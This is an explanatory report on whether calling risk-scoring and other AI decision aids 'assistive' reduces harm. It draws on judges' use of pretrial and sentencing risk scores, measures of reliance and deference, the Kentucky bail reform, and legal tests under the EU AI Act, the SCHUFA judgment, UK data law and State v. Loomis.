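# Does calling an AI system "assistive" reduce its risk? Evidence from judges and risk scores

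## What "assistive" means and how the claim can be tested

Many AI systems that affect people's liberty, health or income produce a score or a suggestion and leave the decision to a person. Developers and public agencies often call these systems assistive, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, regulate certain systems more lightly if they only support a human decision. This *assistive label* rests on the idea of a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect and so has a chance to stop a mistake. Criminal courts offer the best test of this idea because judges have worked with *risk scores* for years, and researchers have compared the scores with the judges' decisions. Risk scores are numbers or categories that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court.

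Most instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). The difference matters less for this report, which is about how judges use the advice they receive. Still, a fluent written argument from an AI system might sway people differently than a numerical score does.

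### One bail hearing

The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* is a sample of the report that the state's judges receive. It describes a fictitious 41-year-old arrested in Montana on April 8, 2026, for criminal trespass and a first-offense theft. The report lists the charges and the answers to nine questions about age, the current charge and the person's record. The person scores 2 out of 6 for missing court and 3 out of 6 for a new arrest, and gets a "No" on the flag that marks a raised chance of arrest for a violent offense. Missing a court date and being arrested again while awaiting trial together make up *pretrial misconduct*. According to notes at the bottom, people with this court score have a 90% chance of appearing, and people with this arrest score have a 75% chance of staying free of arrest. Under "Presumptive Release Conditions", the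 report lists the lowest level of monitoring.

According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use this tool, the judge also has the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and information about the person's work, housing, family ties and health. The prosecution and defense may argue, and victims may speak.

All of this has to happen in very little time. Stemen and Griffin (2024), in *Some Observations*, compared pretrial hearings in Illinois before and after a 2023 reform that abolished cash bail. In the four counties they observed both times, hearings before the reform almost always took between four and six minutes. Afterwards the county medians ranged from four to seven minutes, although hearings in which the state sought detention had medians of 10 to 30. A judge with five minutes cannot do much independent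 checking, though hearings in Montana may well differ in length.

### From nine answers to a recommendation

The tool in the Montana example is the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use. Its scoring is public, and anyone can calculate a score by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each answer. The points for the new-arrest score are as follows.

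| Factor | Points available | Sample defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 0 |
| Charge already pending | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 1 for once, 2 for more | 0 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 3 |

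A total of 3 or 4 points converts to a 3 on the six-point scale. The score for missing court uses a separate table, in which the defendant's earlier conviction earns one point, which converts to a 2. The violence flag requires at least four points on a third table, and this defendant has one point.

The points reflect how strongly each factor was associated with each outcome in about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers.

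Local officials draw up a grid that assigns a level of release conditions to each pair of scores, since the arithmetic doesn't settle what a court should do. The Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns Level 1, which means basic conditions and reminders of court dates, to a person who scores 2 and 3. The grid of Tuolumne County, California (2024), assigns Level 2 to the same pair. Each place defines its own levels, so Level 2 in one need not match Level 2 in the other. But the difference does not follow in any simple way from the risk. In Tuolumne's grid, the chance of a new arrest for this pair is slightly lower than in Montana's (22% against 25%), and the chance of missing court is somewhat higher (15% against 10%). According to a footnote in Montana's grid, its levels reflect how an advisory committee chose to allocate the state's pretrial resources.

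*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) centers on the distinction between predictions and recommendations. A prediction estimates what will happen, while a recommendation explicitly suggests an action, such as "release". Someone makes a policy choice about which recommendation to attach to a prediction, since the same prediction is compatible with many. Albright places decision systems on a spectrum, from those that give the human no algorithmic information to those in which a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome. In between are systems that give the human only a prediction and systems that add a recommendation. The assistive label covers both, and there is no reason to assume that judges respond to them in the same way.

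### Authority and harm

To call an AI system "assistive" is to claim both that a human has the power to decide and that bad outcomes are therefore less likely than they would be if the system's output took effect by itself.

Official descriptions of the Public Safety Assessment mostly make the claim about authority. The final decision "always lies with the judge", according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, and the tool recommends neither release nor detention. The Montana Court Administrator's Office does describe a recommendation, but says it "in no way impedes a judge's discretion or authority". Such claims can be checked by reading the law, and court data cannot confirm or refute them. Under Montana's statute, courts "may use" a validated tool when deciding on release, and the state's grid lets judges deviate because of the circumstances of the defendant or the case.

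Testing the claim about harm, by contrast, requires data, because a judge with complete authority might never use it, or might use it often and badly. Practical pressures also affect how much of that authority judges use. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises courts to limit the kinds of situations in which judges depart from the grid, since otherwise exceptions "may overshadow the rule". This is sensible advice about consistency, but a court that follows it discourages the departures through which a human could correct the system, even though the judge's legal authority hasn't changed.

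"Less likely" also needs a comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are often confused: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to another. For example, an accurate tool changes nothing if judges ignore it. Testing the assistive label requires a fourth comparison, between the system with a human reviewing it and the same system without review. Courts almost never run the unreviewed version, so much of the evidence comes from comparing judges with and without the tool. Such comparisons can show whether the advice changes judges' decisions, but not whether judges remove the system's errors.

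### Agreement, deference and overrides

An *override* is a human decision that differs from the recommendation, and the *adherence rate* is the share of cases in which the decision matches it. Both are easy to measure but harder to interpret, because they don't show what the judge would have done without the advice.

*Deference* is following the advice because the system gave it, when the person would otherwise have decided differently. Two judges can have the same adherence rate but differ in how often they defer. Suppose each hears 100 cases and matches the recommendation in 85. The first judge would have made those 85 decisions anyway, so the advice changed none of them. The second judge would have agreed with the recommendation in only 60 cases without seeing it, and deferred in 25 of the other 40.

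Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into a definition. They measure reliance as a conditional probability:

reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ human's own judgment)

Only cases where the human and the AI initially disagree count, because reliance has no meaning when they already agree. For the judge who never changed a decision in response to the advice, reliance is 0 out of 15. For the judge who gave way, it is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Calculating reliance therefore requires knowing the human's own judgment. Laboratory studies usually obtain it by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this two-step design in 20 of them. The design lets researchers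 count how often people switch, as well as how often they agree. In an ordinary bail hearing, the judge decides only once, with the score already available. Judges often don't state their reasons either. Stemen and Griffin found that before the Illinois reform, judges in the four counties announced between 49% and 88% of their bond decisions without giving a reason.

Deferring to the system is the better choice when the system is right and the judge would have been wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) compares two patterns of deference that are a concern. *Automation bias* means relying too much on automated advice, even when other information contradicts it. The idea comes from research in aviation and health care, where earlier studies attribute the bias to a belief that machines are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental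 work. A judge shows automation bias by following a risk score even when the police report reveals a pending charge that the score does not account for.

*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits one's own beliefs, aims or stereotypes about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc derive the idea from research on officials who give more weight to information that confirms what they already think. A judge might accept high scores for defendants from one neighborhood and dismiss equally high scores for those from another. This judge's overall adherence rate would be middling, which would look like independent judgment.

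Another, simpler reason why a high override rate does not prove safety is that overrides can be wrong. Counting overrides does not show whether judges are using information that the algorithm lacks or reintroducing the human error it was meant to remove, a question that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang raise about bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

### When review reduces errors

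A little algebra makes the claim about harm precise. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is wrong with probability p. A human overrides wrong advice at rate a and right advice at rate b. With only two options, every override of wrong advice fixes an error and every override of right advice creates one. The share of errors after review is therefore

p·(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b

Without review it is simply p. Review reduces errors only if

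p·a > (1 − p)·b

so the errors that the human fixes must outnumber the ones that the human adds.

Take 1,000 hypothetical cases in which the system gives wrong advice in 200.

| Reviewer | Share of advice overridden | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrides 30% at random | 30% | 60 | 240 | 380 |
| Overrides 60% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice | 16% | 120 | 40 | 120 |

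The random reviewer looks the most vigilant but nearly doubles the number of errors. The careful reviewer overrides the system about half as often and removes 40% of the errors. Overriding at random reduces errors only when the advice is wrong more than half the time, and the court would then do better to drop the system.

The same test can be expressed in terms of signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of how well people tell one kind of item from another. In these terms, a is the hit rate and b is the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. The random reviewer has a d′ of 0, whatever their override rate, and the careful reviewer has a d′ of about 1.9. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to how people check AI output. According to the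 paper, a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious. An audit that counted only a court's successful overrides would have the same flaw.

Rearranging the condition gives a/b > (1 − p)/p, so the more accurate the system is, the better the human must be at telling wrong advice from right advice to improve on it. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time, the human must be more than four times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. If it is wrong 5% of the time, that ratio must exceed 19.

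Some recent experiments outside the courts give a rough idea of how well people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. If 20% of the advice is wrong (p) and people override 40% of that wrong advice (a), review reduces errors only if they override less than 10% of the right advice. The value of a may also change as systems improve. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that human review reduced false matches by commercial software. But at the strictest setting, where the software made the fewest false matches, the rate at which people caught them was less than half the rate at looser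 settings, presumably because the remaining false matches were harder to spot.

Some of the formula's assumptions fit courts poorly. For example, it treats all errors as equally bad, but many people would weigh needless detention differently from a release that ends in a new crime. If fixing an error avoids harm V and adding one causes harm C, the weighted condition is p·a·V > (1 − p)·b·C. Choosing the weights is a value judgment, and so is choosing the level of risk at which a tool's advice changes from "release" to something stricter.

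It also assumes that "wrong" has a clear meaning. In the Montana example, a quarter of people with the defendant's arrest score are expected to be arrested again. If every release that ends in arrest counts as an error, then advice to release such people is wrong a quarter of the time, even if the tool's percentages are accurate. A judge can do better than the advice only by knowing something that distinguishes that quarter from the rest. Guo and colleagues account for this by separating the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A person who overrides the AI at exactly the right rate can still perform poorly by choosing the wrong cases to override.

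### What court records can reveal

Courts rarely record what a judge would have done without the advice, so researchers look for situations that approximate it. Two designs recur in the court studies.

One test, called regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. On the score that Kentucky once used, 13 points counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, so if judges treat them very differently, the label or the recommendation attached to it is the likely cause. The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off, and its results apply only to people near it.

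The other design, difference-in-differences, compares changes in cases that a new policy affects with changes in cases that it doesn't. Suppose a court introduces a recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Their release rate rises from 40% to 55%, while the rate for high-risk defendants, who get no recommendation, rises from 20% to 25%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two rates changed by the same amount in earlier years. Albright also combines the two designs by measuring how much the jump at a cut-off changes once a policy begins. This removes the influence of anything that already differed at the cut-off.

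Both designs can show that advice changed decisions. It is harder to show that the decisions improved, because pretrial misconduct can be observed only among people whom judges released (the selection problem). McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of those released commit misconduct, the total could have been anywhere from 14 to 44 if all 100 had been released. A judge with a low misconduct rate among released defendants may have chosen well, or may just have jailed a lot of people.

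When a tool recommends release and the judge agrees, the outcome is eventually known, so court records show whether the recommendation was wrong. When the judge overrides the tool and detains the person, nobody learns what would have happened after release. The records therefore show which release advice was bad when judges followed it, but not when they rejected it. Estimating a and b for real judges therefore takes extra assumptions or special statistical methods, such as those that Angelova and colleagues developed for bail. Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, but they are usually less realistic. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the people making the decisions were novices at the task.

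## How the law treats AI that advises a human

Lawmakers and courts that want to regulate advice by its influence find, as researchers do, that influence is hard to observe, so they use different proxies for it. Under the EU AI Act, the decisive fact is the purpose for which a system is supplied. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly a decision-maker relies on a score. Under a 2025 British statute, the test is whether a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence.

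These tests also have different consequences. High-risk status under the AI Act creates duties for the people who make or use a system. The two data protection tests determine what rights the affected person has, and the Wisconsin rule determines whether a sentence stands.

### Intended purpose under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Their makers must, among other things, manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them (Article 14). A system can be high-risk because of product safety law or because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and justice.

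Two entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act matter most here. One covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The other covers systems that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Under the Act, law enforcement authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so a probation service that prepares a risk report for a judge could fall under the second entry.

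The law classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company or agency that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system under Annex III, because a person's presence does not change what the system is for. A provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight can hardly be a reason to treat a system as low-risk.

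Careful wording doesn't help a provider much either. In its chapter on general principles, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would classify several AI components as one system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals.

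### The filter mechanism

A system that supports a human decision can still be exempt, but only if it gives limited kinds of support. Under Article 6(3), the *filter mechanism*, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article sets out four conditions, and a system has to meet only one. The examples below all come from the European Commission.

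| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Scoring or ranking the documents, or labeling them "useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting decision-making patterns, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefits decisions with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
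| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending or evaluating the outcome of a particular case |

The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a system is not "materially influencing" a decision if it has no impact on the substance, and therefore the outcome, of that decision. But the Commission uses the phrase to interpret the four conditions, not as a separate test. A vendor could not avoid high-risk status by showing that judges ignore its risk score, because the score would still fail the conditions. A system that meets a condition may avoid high-risk status even though some risks remain.

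The Commission's treatment of preparatory tasks comes closest to addressing the assistive label directly. A system can count as preparatory if it gives general information that supports a person's assessment, but not if it produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", because the Commission considers that role decisive. Like the assistive label, this is an assumption about human behavior, and the Commission offers no measurements to support it. The assumption covers both predictions and recommendations, which Albright distinguishes, because a case-specific risk estimate is an evaluation even without a suggested action. It seems reasonable as a rule for deciding which systems need safeguards before anyone can know how judges will respond.

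The condition on decision-making patterns allows AI a more substantive role because the human has already decided. The system may compare that decision with earlier ones and point out discrepancies, but a person must then carry out a "proper" review. The Commission says this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and must consider both what went into the original assessment and the system's result. This order also helps because the person forms a judgment before the AI can influence it.

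A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as their reliability or likely behavior. Predicting what people will do counts as profiling, though sorting them by age or height may not. A reoffending score therefore cannot use the filter mechanism. The exclusion can also protect decision-makers. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for deviations in hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling. A tool that assessed judges in the same way would presumably also be high-risk.

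### Tools for courts

The Act treats only some of the software that assists judges in their ordinary work as high-risk. Recital 61 leaves purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymizing judgments, outside the high-risk category for justice. Transcribing a hearing seems to fall outside it too, because it changes the format of information without evaluating it. Software that drafts a judgment from the case file is high-risk because it applies the law to the facts of a case, and that remains its purpose even if the judge rewrites every line of the draft.

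Legal research is harder to classify. Annex III expressly mentions researching the law, but a tool that only retrieves relevant provisions resembles the Commission's benefits example and might qualify as preparatory. If the tool also explained how the provisions apply to the defendant, it would be evaluating the case.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on who uses it as well as on its task. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's (2026) summary of the draft, tools that lawyers use fall outside the justice category because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same drafting software could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a defense lawyer does.

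### Status and dates

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also appears not to have adopted a final version yet. Its page for the guidelines offers only the drafts of May 19, 2026. The news section of *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on November 24, mentions no final version, although this omission is weak evidence.

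The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for Annex III systems, but the "AI omnibus", an amending law, postponed them to December 2, 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). One reason was that technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

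Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A court that adopts a risk score in 2026 might therefore use it for almost four years before the high-risk duties apply.

The omnibus did not change the filter mechanism's conditions. Its additions to Article 6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, concern safety components and product testing. Providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies for the filter. They must still document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, though the omnibus shortened the registration form. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

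### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

The Court of Justice took a different approach in case C-634/21, which concerned a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her data. The agency gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, which is close to calling the score assistive.

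The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, a bank employee's involvement could mean that the article didn't apply to any part of the process.

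The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA could have avoided the duty to explain an automated decision by saying that the bank made it, and the bank often would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

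Under this test, a human in the loop does not help if that person mostly follows the score. But the court did not say how much a decision must depend on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The court also relied on the share of low scores that ended in refusal, which is close to an adherence rate and is weak evidence of deference for the same reason. Inferring deference from that share is probably safe in consumer lending, since a bank that pays for a score and refuses nearly everyone below a certain level is likely to be using it. A high adherence rate would be more ambiguous for judges, who see much more information than loan officers do.

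The SCHUFA judgment does not directly govern criminal courts, because the GDPR leaves the processing of data for criminal justice to a separate directive, (EU) 2016/680. Article 11 of that directive restricts decisions based solely on automated processing in similar terms, but courts have yet to decide whether the reasoning in SCHUFA applies to it.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

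The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation when involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The Act adds a similar definition to the separate rules for law enforcement.

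When organizations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, they must inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved. The assistive label therefore has more legal effect here than under the AI Act, as long as the human has a real role in the decision.

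The statute does not specify what makes involvement meaningful. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Judges have both, but it is harder to tell whether a judge with five minutes and a score actually considers the rest of the case. A written policy can establish authority, and training records can support a claim of competence, but neither shows what happened in a particular hearing.

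SCHUFA and the British test can also give different results for the same decision. A judge might read the whole file, listen to both sides and then use the score to decide every close case. On most readings of the British test, that is meaningful involvement, but the judge still draws strongly on the score, which is the test in SCHUFA.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on sentencing scores predates all of these rules. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offenses connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him high on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness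 of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy, because the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. The score described groups of offenders, although he was entitled to an individualized sentence. It also took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that the score drew on public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check and dispute. It also found that including gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on gender.

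The court came closest to addressing the assistive label when it considered the argument about individualized sentencing. It accepted that a challenge might succeed if a score were the determinative factor in a sentence. The score was not determinative in this case because other factors independently supported the sentence, and the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Under the ruling, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider the scores when assessing whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, though not as the determinative factor, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence.

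The first two limits are hard to separate from the permitted use. When the alternative to probation is prison, a judge who concludes from a score that supervision would be unsafe is close to choosing prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw a clearer line in a concurring opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction resembles the one between seeing advice and deferring to it, and is just as hard to verify from outside.

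The court also required a written warning in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. It must tell judges that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rely on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
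- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin (the warning must also note that such tools need regular monitoring and updating);
- the developers designed COMPAS for decisions by corrections officials after sentencing.

Most of these points give a judge reasons to doubt the score in general, but little help in telling whether it is wrong about a particular defendant. The judge would need to know that to remove errors without adding new ones. Researchers have since tested such warnings in an experiment.

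### One score under four tests

A hypothetical machine-learning model estimates a person's chance of reoffending from their current offense, criminal record, age and employment. (A fixed table of points, like the one behind the Public Safety Assessment, might not meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system.) The vendor markets the model to sentencing judges as decision support. Three courts use it, and each sentences 100 people whom the model labels high-risk. The first row of the table shows the sentences the judges would have imposed without the score, which nobody could observe in practice. In this simplified example, every change is from probation to prison, and the data protection tests apply to criminal courts as they do elsewhere.

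| | Judges defer to the score | Judges agree with it independently | Judges mostly decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences without the score | 57 | 97 | 58 |
| Prison sentences with the score | 97 | 97 | 60 |
| Sentences that the score changed | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| SCHUFA | Score probably counts as a decision | Probably not a decision | Not a decision |
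| UK test | Depends on how judges considered each case | Meaningful involvement, if they considered each case | Meaningful involvement |
| Loomis | Improper in the 40 changed cases | Allowed with warnings | Allowed with warnings, except perhaps in 2 cases |

The AI Act applies the same way to all three courts because it doesn't take into account how they use the score. Some versions of the model could be illegal in the EU. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists individual crime prediction among nine banned practices, but Article 5 bans only predictions based solely on profiling or on personality traits. A model that also considers the current offense and past convictions probably falls outside the ban, although the boundary is not sharp. The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment, based on objective facts, of whether someone was involved in a crime,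 but the exception doesn't cover predictions of whether they will commit another.

The other three tests distinguish between the courts in principle, but they would be hard to apply to the first two columns in practice. Both courts send 97 of the 100 people to prison, so their records look the same, although the score changed 40 sentences in one court and none in the other. The British test avoids part of this problem because it is based on the judge's involvement rather than the score's effect. But the deferring court could pass that test if its judges read every file carefully before letting the score decide.

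In Loomis, the evidence that the score had made no difference was the trial judge's own statement, made after the defendant challenged the sentence. He may well have been right, but people do not always know what influenced them, and a judge whose sentence is being challenged has a reason to say the score did not matter. The duty to name independent factors has a similar weakness, because almost any criminal case has some. A judge in the deferring court could cite the seriousness of the offense in all 40 changed cases, and an appeals court would have little basis for objecting.

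The AI Act avoids these evidentiary problems, but the provider sets the intended purpose before anyone has used the system. The hypothetical model therefore has the same classification whether the deferring court or the independent one uses it. A system's use can also change, as it did when courts began using COMPAS, a tool for corrections officials, in sentencing. Article 25 of the Act partly covers this, because a court that puts a system to a new, high-risk use can take on the provider's duties, but only if someone notices that the use has changed.

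## Natural experiments: whether recommendations change judges' decisions

Kentucky offers an unusually good test of whether recommendations change judges' decisions. Its judges were already hearing risk levels when the state added recommendations, so Albright could look for the effect of the recommendations alone.

### The Kentucky reform

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The defendant is not on the call, no prosecutor has reviewed the charges, and the judge decides in a few minutes. A central question is whether to require *money bail*, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. In a 2018 case McKay describes, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

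At the time of the reform, officers used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. Judges heard only whether the total counted as low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more).

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade. It recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". The law also required officers and judges to discuss the defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional.

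The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had waived money bail in only 32%. According to Albright, a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail.

### Two comparisons

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011, to June 30, 2013, when the scoring method did not change. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, which could have changed the mix of people in jail, so she left those offenses out.

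Her first comparison is a difference-in-differences, with high-risk cases as the comparison group because they gained no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more than the high-risk share, an increase of about 50% from the starting level of 31%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 points at a score of 0, where 60% of defendants already avoided money bail, and 10.1 points at a score of 13, where 18% did.

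The two groups followed similar paths before the reform. But the scoring method had changed in March, so Albright could check this over less than three months, which is a short period for detecting a trend.

The second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. After the reform, those with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. The recommendation cannot account for all of this gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for the first group and "high" for the second. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rose abruptly at the cut-off, from around 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. This is a relative increase of about 40%, since 16% of defendants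 just above the cut-off avoided money bail.

### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Both estimates could still be too high. If some judges had not been hearing the risk levels before June 2011, the reform gave them a new prediction along with a recommendation, and the comparisons would mix the two effects.

Albright used the other cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, to find out how often judges had been using the levels. The level changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation stays the same, so any gap between the two groups should reflect the level alone.

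| Cut-off | What differs across it | Gap before the reform | Gap after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | Risk level | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | Risk level, felony convictions and, after the reform, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

Before the reform, the gap at the lower cut-off was 80% as large as it was afterward. If every judge who heard the levels reacted to them in the same way, judges were already using them in about 80% of cases.

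That figure makes it possible to bound the effect of the recommendation. Let R be the effect of the recommendation at the upper cut-off, L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and F the effect of the difference in felony convictions. In percentage points,

after the reform: R + L + F = 12.7

before the reform: 0.8·L + F = 6.5

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = 6.2 − 0.2·L. An earlier felony conviction should not make judges more lenient, so F is at least zero and L is at most 8.1. R must then be between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

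The range depends on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of data before the reform. But a fairly large error in that estimate would not change the conclusion, because by the same algebra the lower bound stays above zero as long as judges had been using the levels in more than about 51% of cases. Even that bound assumes that felony convictions made no difference to judges, which is hard to believe. The bounds do not include ordinary sampling error, so the true range is wider than 4.6 to 6.2.

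Albright also ran a simpler check on defendants who were obviously low risk. They faced only misdemeanor charges and had a score of 0, which meant they had no earlier convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is "low risk". Yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This group made up only 7% of cases, but the result is persuasive because it does not depend on the 80% estimate.

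### Frequent refusals and real influence

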